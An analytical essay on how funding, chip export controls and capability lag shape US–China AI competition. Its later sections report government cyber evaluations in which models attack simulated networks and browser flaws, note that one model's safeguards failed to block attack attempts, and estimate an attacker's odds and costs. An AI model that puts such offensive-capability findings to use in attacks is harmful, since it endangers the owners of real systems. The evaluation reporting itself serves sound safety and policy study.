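OpenAI and Anthropic needed money ahead of revenue to do frontier work when they began. Anthropic needs less of it now, since payments from its customers covered nearly all its costs in the first nine months of 2026. Laboratories that follow the leaders also need less. Some train their models on answers from stronger ones, which is called distillation. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking this. Partly for that reason, Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5,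 a model with about 3 trillion parameters. If following the leaders gets more expensive, finance will matter more to Chinese laboratories than it has so far.

Countries differ in how much loss-tolerant money they have, but the totals for 2024 are out of date. DeepSeek alone raised more than twice as much in 2026 as private investors put into all Chinese AI companies in 2024. Investors gave less money to laboratories without a famous model. Chan (2026) told a US House committee, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, that limited capital and limited access to chips both constrain Chinese laboratories, especially startups.

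The effect of the terms is clearest in how Chinese investors divide their money. Wang counts 610 funding rounds for Chinese robotics and similar startups in the first nine months of 2025, worth about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion). That is roughly what DeepSeek raised in its first round, but the average round here was only about $11 million. China had enough money for a large training run, but its investors spread it over hundreds of small companies.

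But founders also choose their investors. DeepSeek's founder paid for the laboratory himself until he could find shareholders who accepted his goal. In such a case the founder's plan shapes the terms of the funding, and the argument that finance decides the path has cause and effect backwards.

### Customers who pay for software

Zhao (2026), in *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races*, attributes much of the difference between the two countries to customers. In 2024, software spending was $368.5 billion in the United States and $61.8 billion in China, or about $2,284 and $84 per employed person. Chinese consumers also expect chatbots to be free. Baidu tried charging for its best model but gave up in April 2025. Investors who doubt that anyone will pay for a better model have good reason not to fund one, so a shortage of finance may result from a shortage of customers.

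The $84 figure probably overstates the problem. China's workforce includes more than 100 million farm workers, and Chinese companies often buy software as part of a larger project that includes installation and custom work. Chinese laboratories can also sell abroad, where MiniMax earned over 70 per cent of its revenue. Z.ai's customers kept buying after it doubled its prices, but its sales in the third quarter of 2026 were only about a fortieth of Anthropic's.

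Paying customers explain much of what American laboratories can afford now, but not how they started. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI had nothing to sell, and Microsoft was guessing that customers would appear.

Wang goes further than Zhao and argues that the supply of funding "is not the binding constraint" on Chinese AI companies, which need foreign buyers because so many of them compete at home. This is plausible for most of the industry, which makes robots, applications and components. It fits frontier research less well, because a laboratory with few customers can still train a large model if a wealthy enough backer funds it.

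### What Beijing asks for, and where researchers work

The Chinese government's main policy on using AI is AI Plus, which the cabinet set out in detail in August 2025. Under the policy, ministries and local governments are to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods and services, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The target is for the use of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, though it is unclear how anyone would measure this. In Chan's reading, Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that improves many industries and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence.

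AI Plus came too late, in August 2025, to have set China's course. American laboratories were already ahead by then, and the United States had been restricting chip sales to China for almost three years. Beijing may have emphasised deployment partly because it was the kind of AI work China could do on a large scale. Its earlier plans were more ambitious. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. AI Plus also calls for stronger basic models and more computing power.

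Government goals are hard to separate from finance as an explanation for a country's path, because China's central government pursues its goals largely through funding. A city official who buys shares in a robot factory to please the central government is both acting on a government goal and financing AI.

Talent explains less of the gap between America and China. Chan notes that up to half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022 were Chinese, and that American researchers recognise the innovations in Chinese laboratories' technical papers. Many Chinese researchers work in the United States, where laboratories can offer them more money and chips, so finance partly determines where talent ends up. Talent better explains why some countries have money but no leading laboratory. Abu Dhabi could afford to buy shares in American laboratories, but its Falcon models never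 led the world.

### The case for chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light and come only from ASML. They use older machines and repeat the printing steps, which costs more and ruins more chips.

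Chinese chipmakers have still grown quickly. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 domestic companies had nearly 41 per cent. Chan cites plans for about 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips and 500,000 from its smaller rival Cambricon in 2026, though each of these chips is much weaker than Nvidia's best.

Many Chinese companies got around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. BIS (2026), the export control office of the US Commerce Department, said a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 would stop companies from using remote computing to avoid existing restrictions.

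According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, at one data centre or a linked group. An Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 H100s would reach the threshold. By the earlier estimate, Mistral trained Large 4 on the equivalent of about 12,000 H100s.

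Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though many American-owned buyers are exempt.

This will probably slow training more than deployment. A company can answer users' questions from many small, separate data centres, but it usually trains a large model on thousands of closely connected chips.

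Moonshot is an example of how the rule might affect a well-funded laboratory. Its valuation rose by two thirds between June and October. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the company wanted more of Nvidia's advanced chips for a model significantly larger than its newly released Kimi K3. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but The Business Times reports that it now expects a gap of 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

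That expectation comes from unnamed sources and describes the worst case. Moonshot might keep some access through licences or through data centres below the threshold. Still, its funding had improved just before its outlook got worse, so a lack of money is an unlikely cause. The rule may also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into 2027, even though Z.ai's July share sale was meant to pay for this kind of work.

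### What more money could buy

Tencent is an even better test, because it has large profits and has started spending them. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reported that Tencent's capital expenditure reached 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier and more than its net profit. Its president, Martin Lau, nevertheless said that the new rule "sets everyone back in China" and that the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model would take longer to train.

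Some of Tencent's spending was prepayment under long contracts. Lau also told analysts that equipment was expensive in 2026 and 2027 and should be much cheaper in 2028 (郑, 2026, *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*). Computing therefore grew by less than the sixfold rise in spending.

Three months after Alibaba's August share sale, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that changes in computing rules might lead it to cut its long-term building targets and overall investment plan (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). According to Caixin, the target at risk is more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032. JPMorganChase puts the total for all data centres in China today at about 32 gigawatts. If Alibaba cuts its plans because it can't get chips, money is not its main constraint. But Alibaba also spent 34.5 billion yuan more cash in the quarter than its businesses brought in, so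 Wu had a financial reason to cut as well, and he may have found it easier to blame Washington than to admit this.

A Chinese laboratory with more money can get more computing by outbidding its rivals, but China as a whole can't in the short run. Huawei and Cambricon will supply 1.25 million chips in 2026 if they meet their plans. The factories are already making as many chips as they can, so doubling every buyer's budget would mostly double the price.

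How China divides its funding matters even when chips are the main limit, because funding many companies spreads a fixed number of chips among them.

Over several years, money can increase the supply of AI chips. Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, which it expects to provide most of its new AI chips after 2027. Ganglani quotes Wu as saying that T-Head's chips can already train even ultra-large models, but Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reports that he expects this by the first quarter of 2027. T-Head also depends on scarce factory capacity.

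Laboratories can spend money on efficiency instead. Chan describes several methods that Chinese laboratories use heavily. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, activates only some of its parameters for each piece of text, so it needs less computation. Quantization stores the model's numbers less precisely, which saves memory but can make the answers worse. American laboratories use these methods too, and can combine them with far more chips.

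Deployment is the easiest thing for a Chinese company to buy. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said that the company could run its models on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Tencent plans to offer its AI assistant, Xiaowei, to all 1.4 billion WeChat users, and about 30 million people already use the assistant each day. The chip controls thus give even a rich Chinese company a reason to favour applied work. Someone who looked only at the company's spending might wrongly conclude that its investors had demanded this.

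### Evidence that can separate the causes

The order of events favours finance as an explanation for the early American lead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the first broad chip controls, so those controls can't have created the lead. Foreign investors had been pulling out of Chinese venture capital since 2018. But American laboratories also had an early start in research and close ties to cloud companies, and the dates alone can't separate the effects of these advantages from the effects of money.

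OpenAI can be compared before and after it took investors' money. It began in 2015 as a non-profit with pledges of $1 billion, but received only about $130 million in donations. In March 2019 it created a company that could take investment, and Microsoft put in $1 billion that July. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced early in 2019. OpenAI was in the same country and used the same supplier's chips throughout, so money is the most likely reason it could train a much larger model. But it had changed its structure because it already wanted to build larger models, and Microsoft's investment helped pay for them.

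Chinese laboratories have very different owners but similar aims. DeepSeek began with a hedge fund's money, Moonshot raised venture capital, Z.ai listed in Hong Kong, and Alibaba uses its own profits and money from share sales. All four train large general models. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. But these four are survivors, and finance may have determined which companies could continue. Wang reports that many other Chinese companies that started out building such models have since accepted lower valuations, changed their business or closed.

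Money and chips will not produce a frontier model if the people in charge would rather buy one. Apple had plenty of cash and, like every large company in the United States, could buy Nvidia's chips, but it chose to use Google's model.

Investors also favor laboratories that have already succeeded. Anthropic raised almost a thousand times as much in November 2026, when it had a large business, as it did in 2021. DeepSeek was world-famous before it took any outside money. National investment totals for 2026 therefore partly reflect which laboratories were already succeeding. OpenAI and Anthropic both received some money before they had a product, which is better evidence that finance came first. That early money helped them build models that attracted customers and more investors, so a modest early advantage could grow into a very large one.

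The evidence suggests that finance did much to put American laboratories ahead and keep them there, but that by late 2026 chips had become a tighter limit than money on China's best-funded laboratories. If the United States relaxed its chip export controls, those laboratories would quickly need much more money, and finance could become their main constraint again.

### Whether America and China are running different races

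Many analysts say that America is betting on the frontier and China on deployment. JPMorganChase says the two governments are making fundamentally different bets on how to win at AI. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists other supporters of this view. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu argue that artificial general intelligence distracts American companies while China concentrates on near-term uses. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, has asked whether the United States is racing toward the wrong finish line. In Chan's version, China runs several races at once, in efficiency, adoption and physical products such as robots.

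This describes Beijing's priorities better than those of China's leading laboratories. Chan himself notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving general intelligence. Moonshot and Z.ai are working on much larger models. Alibaba's division for AI research and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan (about $1.6 billion) in the third quarter, three times as much as a year earlier, on revenue of 4.4 billion yuan. Part of that loss came from running a popular app, but a company interested only in quick returns would be unlikely to accept such a loss.

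It is also doubtful that China leads in deployment. CSIS compares three surveys that give three different answers.

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use among those surveyed | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

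The surveys measured different things, and a manager who says a company uses AI may mean anything from a trial to a complete change in how it works. In the SAS survey, American organisations were slightly more likely than Chinese ones to have fully implemented AI. Microsoft's percentages still work out to about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States, because China has a much larger population.

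China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024, compared with 393,700 in the United States. Most factory robots repeat programmed movements, so this lead is better evidence of China's strength in automation than of its use of advanced AI. Chan says many people regard the American companies Waymo and Tesla as the world leaders in self-driving cars.

American companies also deploy AI on an enormous scale, through ChatGPT and the large cloud businesses. A country that spends $500 billion on AI, half of it on frontier development, still spends more on deployment than a country that spends $100 billion on deployment alone. The United States could therefore favor frontier development and still do more applied work than China.

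The two efforts also overlap. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, so some of what surveys count as American adoption depends on research that Alibaba paid for.

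## Where a risky capability jump is likely to appear first

A capability jump is an increase in what an AI model can do that is large and sudden enough to outpace existing tests and safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, recorded one in 2026 on its cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for testing attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at the hardest range. GPT-6 Astra, available by October, succeeded in every run it completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had built that range after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat an easier one in April.

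Fast progress is a jump only if testers can't predict it. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that newer models had since surpassed the projections.

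A high benchmark score doesn't prove that a jump has happened. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on several general tests, but it trailed them badly at attacking software. A product launch doesn't prove a jump either, because a company can put an old model into an app for a billion people. Criminals can also do harm with an old model, while a new and dangerous one may do none if its developer restricts access. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software.

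A developer's own staff are usually the first to encounter a capability jump. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Outsiders who date a capability by its release will therefore date it too late, and they may miss models that a laboratory never releases.

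### How money helps a laboratory get there first

Researchers can't know in advance which experiment will produce a jump, so a laboratory that runs more experiments has more chances to find one. Most of OpenAI's research spending in 2024 went to experiments and similar research. Money also attracts researchers, who want high pay and plenty of chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

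A leading laboratory can also use its unreleased models to do research. By Mowshowitz's reading of its stock market filing, Anthropic plans to do this. The head start depends on how much the models speed up research. If they make it 20 per cent faster, six weeks of private use gains the laboratory about eight days. If they double the speed, the laboratory gains six weeks, and it can use the resulting model to go faster still.

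Training a frontier AI model may soon cost far more than it does now. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, estimated that a frontier training run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026. The forecast assumes that developers use 2.5 times as much computing each year while the cost of each calculation falls by 25 per cent. At those rates, a run would cost about 12 times as much in 2030, or $18 billion. If memory chips stay scarce and the cost of each calculation falls by only 10 per cent a year, a run would cost $38 billion. Matsuoka expects the cost of copying the previous generation's abilities to fall towards $5 million over the same period. On these figures, many organisations could afford to copy new abilities a generation later, but only a few could afford to develop them first.

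The richest company doesn't always lead. Google has far larger profits than OpenAI or Anthropic, yet it trailed both for much of 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, in October, was the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. In the meantime, Anthropic, which was much poorer, had produced Mythos Preview. Above some very high level of funding, research choices and skill seem to decide who is first. Funding is therefore a better guide to which few laboratories might produce a jump than to which one will.

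### How far behind the followers are

Capability lag is the number of months by which one developer's or country's best model trails the best model anywhere. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, estimates it by treating models like students taking an exam. It gives many models the same tasks and works out each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

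In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks in five fields, including mathematics, software and cyberattacks. A model whose ability score equals a task's difficulty should solve the task half the time. On a rescaled version of this score, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. Every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

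CAISI found that DeepSeek's model was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own tests had suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some of them weren't public, which made them harder to train for. The gap also varied by field. DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 100 per cent for GPT-5.5, but only 44 per cent against 78 at rewriting programs in a different programming language.

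AISI uses a simpler method for cyber skills. It finds an older closed model, one whose parameters the developer keeps private, that performs about as well as a new open-weight model, then counts the months between their releases. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. One of these, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it only matched one released nearly seven months earlier. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

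AISI has since tested Moonshot's newest model, from October, on three harder ranges. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, found that the model had reached the level of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Neither model completed the hardest range in the comparison.

Other estimates use indexes that combine many benchmarks. Epoch AI has one for general ability and another for cyber skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses the cyber index to place Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 used the general one to place Kimi K3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and identifies when a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score.

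| Model | Skills tested | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Kimi K3 | General | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | About 4 months | AISI |
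| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 2 months when its weights came out | Raschka |

Some of these evaluators compare China with the United States, and others compare open models with closed ones. Their results are similar because the best open-weight models are Chinese. But Raschka also found that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out in December 2026, so an open-weight model can lag for reasons other than its country of origin.

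### Whether Kimi K3 closed the gap

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the AI gap with the U.S. had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks". On Artificial Analysis's general ranking, Kimi K3 trailed only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both less than six weeks old. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* summarises the case.

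Kimi K3's cyber results were much weaker. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control, the most serious result, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not gain it on any. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached between steps 28 and 29. The assessment does not convert these results into a lag in months, and its overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based only on the browser test.

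Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 to well-known benchmarks, and described some brittleness in its performance (*Import AI 465*). But Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on office work using files that nobody outside the company had seen, and Kimi K3 came second, with 1,543 points to Fable 5's 1,574. A model that had only memorised public tests would be unlikely to do so well.

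The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers another explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking in July. Moonshot may have trained the model partly on answers from Anthropic's models, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so it would have had few such answers to learn from. Three months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges. If missing answers explain the earlier weakness, Moonshot soon found another way to teach those skills.

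The estimated lag also depends heavily on the choice of index. scaling01 put Kimi K3's lag at about a month and a half on the Artificial Analysis ranking, but the estimate was around five months on Epoch AI's general index, which adjusts for how hard each benchmark is. More than half of the Artificial Analysis score came from agent work and short coding tasks, which Chinese developers do well. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) adds that each benchmark suits models from a particular period, so a fixed set can't fairly compare models over several years. When a test becomes too easy, both the leader and the follower score close to 100 per cent, which hides the gap between them.

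Most lag estimates count the months since the leader was at the follower's current level. The time until the follower reaches the leader's current level is a better guide to how long a jump will stay in one place. In July, scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's announcement, or in late December 2026 if Moonshot kept to its own faster trend.

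That forecast now looks too slow. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on the index Raschka used than Fable 5, which scaling01 considers about as capable as Mythos Preview. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights less than seven months after the Mythos announcement. The indexes differ, so this isn't an exact test of the forecast.

Evaluations since August have found similar results on cyber skills. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, found in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete software attacks about five months after Mythos Preview. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, more than any other open-weight model it had tested, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

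A lag of four to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate for cyber skills, and the lag on everyday office and coding work is probably shorter. These lags could grow again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models could leave Chinese laboratories up to nine months behind.

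### The chance that a follower gets there first

A country that is eight months behind on average may be 12 months behind on one capability and ahead on another. Suppose the follower's delay has a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of four months. About two thirds of delays would then fall within four months of the average. The follower gets there first whenever its delay is less than zero:

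Chance of being first = Φ(−average lag ÷ standard deviation)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. With an average lag of eight months, a lag of zero is two standard deviations below the average, so about 2 per cent of the curve lies below zero. The table also includes narrower and wider curves.

| Average lag | Standard deviation of 2 months | Standard deviation of 4 months | Standard deviation of 6 months |
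|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | below 0.01% | 2% | 9% |
| 6 months | 0.1% | 7% | 16% |
| 3 months | 7% | 23% | 31% |

The four-month figure is illustrative, since nobody has measured how much the delay varies between dangerous capabilities. The variation matters about as much as the average lag. Raising the figure to six months makes a follower that is eight months behind four times as likely to be first.

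A bell curve also makes extreme results very rare. That assumption fits a follower who copies the leader's methods, because copying can shorten the delay but can't bring it below zero. It is a much worse fit for a laboratory with an unusual approach, which might be years behind on most tasks and then suddenly ahead on one.

The calculation covers a single capability. If there were 20 dangerous capabilities, and a follower had an independent 2 per cent chance of reaching each one first, it would have about a 33 per cent chance of reaching at least one first. The true figure would be lower because the capabilities overlap. For example, a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking too. Even so, a country that is very unlikely to produce any particular jump first can still have a fair chance of producing at least one of them first.

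*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three leading frontier laboratories with a changing group of dozens in China. Five independent followers, each with a 2 per cent chance of making the jump first, would together have about a 10 per cent chance. But the measured lag already compares the best Chinese model with the best American one, so adding more laboratories partly counts the same strength twice. Chinese laboratories are also far from independent, because they learn from one another and compete for the same chips.

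Laboratories could use new models privately before releasing them, which would make China's real lag longer or shorter than the measured one. If American laboratories hold models back for six weeks and their Chinese rivals release at once, a measured lag of eight months is really nine and a half, and the chance that the jump appears first in China falls to just under 1 per cent. If a Chinese laboratory holds its models back for longer than the American ones do, the real lag is shorter than the measured one.

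### Whether cheap ideas favour small laboratories

A clever team with modest funding might produce the next jump if algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that get the same ability from less computing, matters more than the size of the training run. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in what models can do. Kaplan added that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, and that public estimates had usually been too high.

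A well-funded developer can afford a run of that size. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a well-run training job might use 40 per cent of that capacity. At that rate, 100,000 chips would finish in about a month. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the run would cost about $140 million, a tenth of Matsuoka's estimate for a frontier run. DeepSeek raised more than 150 times the rental cost in 2026. The cost of the final training run therefore can't by itself explain why a well-funded follower remains behind.

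Mistral's Large 4 supports the same conclusion. Mistral trained it for two months on the equivalent of 12,000 H100s, which by the same arithmetic is about a quarter of 10²⁶ calculations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that pace, having a quarter of the computing is about as bad as using methods nine months out of date. A laboratory that trains one model with plenty of chips but old methods may gain very little.

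But finding better methods takes computing too. Kaplan called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even while crediting algorithms with most recent progress. Suppose that one idea in 200 works and that testing each idea costs $1 million. A laboratory with $2 billion can test 2,000 ideas and expect to find ten that work. A laboratory with $100 million can test 100, which gives it a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one.

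These invented numbers favour the rich laboratory because they assume an endless supply of equally promising ideas. If there were only 100 ideas worth testing, both laboratories could try them all, and the larger budget would do little except let the rich one finish sooner. Good judgement can also replace some experiments. A team that can discard the worst half of its ideas without testing them can consider twice as many ideas on the same budget.

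The cost of a convincing test also matters. If researchers can check an idea on a small model for $10,000, the smaller laboratory can run 10,000 tests for $100 million, and its main problem becomes thinking of enough ideas. But some methods only show their value in a large model, so a small laboratory may never learn that its idea works. It may also publish the idea and let a richer rival use it first. Publishing can help a large company's rivals too, as when OpenAI built ChatGPT on the transformer, which Google researchers had invented.

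DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case of a small laboratory surprising the industry. In Raschka's comparison, it came 130 days after the first closed model with the same score. DeepSeek showed that it could follow quickly and cheaply, but it did not produce the jump first.

Automated research could strengthen the advantage of having more chips. When models propose and test ideas themselves, a laboratory can use more computing power to do more research without hiring more people. Laboratories behind the leaders are starting to do this too. Clark reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote software that translates AI programs into instructions for graphics chips, and designed a small chip in a single 48-hour run. Moonshot did not report using the software or the chip in the model's own training. If laboratories everywhere automate their research, the one with the best unreleased model and the most chips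 to run it on will probably find new methods fastest. A small laboratory would still have a chance with an approach that the leaders had dismissed.

### What could move the origin

The first large dangerous jump will probably come from a well-funded American laboratory, but a collapse in private AI funding could change this. Matsuoka gives a crash a 25 per cent chance in 2026 to 2030, equal to the most likely of the paper's other four scenarios. The planned data centres will pay for themselves only if demand for AI output roughly doubles every year for four years and customers keep paying high prices for the best models. The 25 per cent is Matsuoka's judgement, and the paper notes that the data since the middle of 2026 are too thin to confirm a change in demand.

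A crash would first shift the lead among companies within the United States. OpenAI still needs outside money, so it would have to cut back soonest. Anthropic has a large reserve but owes much of it to computing suppliers. Google can pay its researchers from profits and could hire people the others laid off. Surviving companies might also rent chips more cheaply, because data centres still work after their owners go bankrupt.

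China would have time to catch up only if the slowdown lasted. If American progress fell to half its normal speed and Chinese laboratories continued at full speed, they would need 16 months to close an eight-month gap. They might slow down too, since they learn from American models and some raise money from the same nervous investors. But most of China's venture money comes from the state, which may keep investing when private investors stop. Matsuoka treats computers that governments buy for public purposes as separate from the boom, because they don't have to earn back their cost. Those computers could keep running through a crash, though so far state-funded models have mostly trailed the frontier.

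A state could also start an emergency programme. China spreads its chips among many companies, and Beijing could order them to pool their computing power. On Epoch AI's figures, a Chinese laboratory with all the computing power that has gone to China would have as much as an American laboratory with about a seventh of the American total. That might be enough to compete at the frontier, but China would have to take chips from services people already use and connect different kinds of chips in distant data centres. The United States could respond with its own programme, which would have far more computing power available.

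A state programme would have less reason than a company to release its models, since it wouldn't need customers. Evaluators who test public models could report a steady eight-month lag while a secret project moved ahead. Some signs would be hard to hide, such as leading researchers ceasing to publish or a sudden shortage of chips for ordinary buyers.

A government might instead stop the leading laboratories. In June 2026 the American government restricted access to Anthropic's best models almost overnight, but the order did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed that laboratories share new models with a testing body up to 30 days before release, according to Clark. Such a review could delay the public's first contact with a capability jump without changing where the jump happens.

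A ban on training would have a larger effect. If the United States stopped training at its leading laboratories for six months and followers continued at full speed, an average lag of eight months would shrink to two. In the earlier example, with a standard deviation of four months, the follower's chance of reaching a given capability first would rise from 2 per cent to 31 per cent. The true rise would be smaller if followers depend on the leaders' new models to make progress. An agreement that stopped training in both countries for the same six months would leave the lag and the odds roughly unchanged.

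## How funding affects caution, release and spread

A dangerous capability can exist inside a laboratory for months without harming anyone outside it. For it to do harm, outsiders usually have to gain access to it with safeguards too weak to prevent misuse, and someone has to use it against a target. These steps can happen in different countries, and each depends on a different kind of funding.

| | What happens | Money that matters most | Likely place in late 2026 |
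|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | A laboratory trains the first model with the capability | Investment or profits that can pay for many failed experiments | A well-funded American laboratory |
| First weakly guarded release | A developer offers the capability without effective safeguards | The developer's need for users, revenue or other companies' chips | A laboratory that publishes its weights, probably a Chinese one |
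| First harmful use | An attacker runs the model against a real target | The attacker's budget for chips or access | Anywhere with poorly defended targets |

In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. But when UK AISI and CAISI tested it, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attack software or break into networks. It completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the versions sold to the public keep them on. The testers published their findings on 23 July, and Moonshot published the model's weights four days later.

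A success rate of one in ten is still useful to an attacker, who can keep trying. If each attempt is independent, 20 attempts have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. The test allowed up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that models process) per attempt, which would cost between $300 and $1,500 at the prices in Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. A real attack would be harder, because the simulated network had no defenders to notice the failures and the testers gave the model its initial access.

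### Why a laboratory gives its weights away

In March 2024, when Kimi was still a closed model, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said that publishing a leading model would probably be irrational and that laggards were more likely to do it. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) quotes the remark. The technology blog Interconnected reports that the first Kimi attracted so little interest that Moonshot decided to publish the weights of later models. American programmers began using those models, and by July 2026 Moonshot was on the front page of the New York Times. Such attention helps a company looking for investors.

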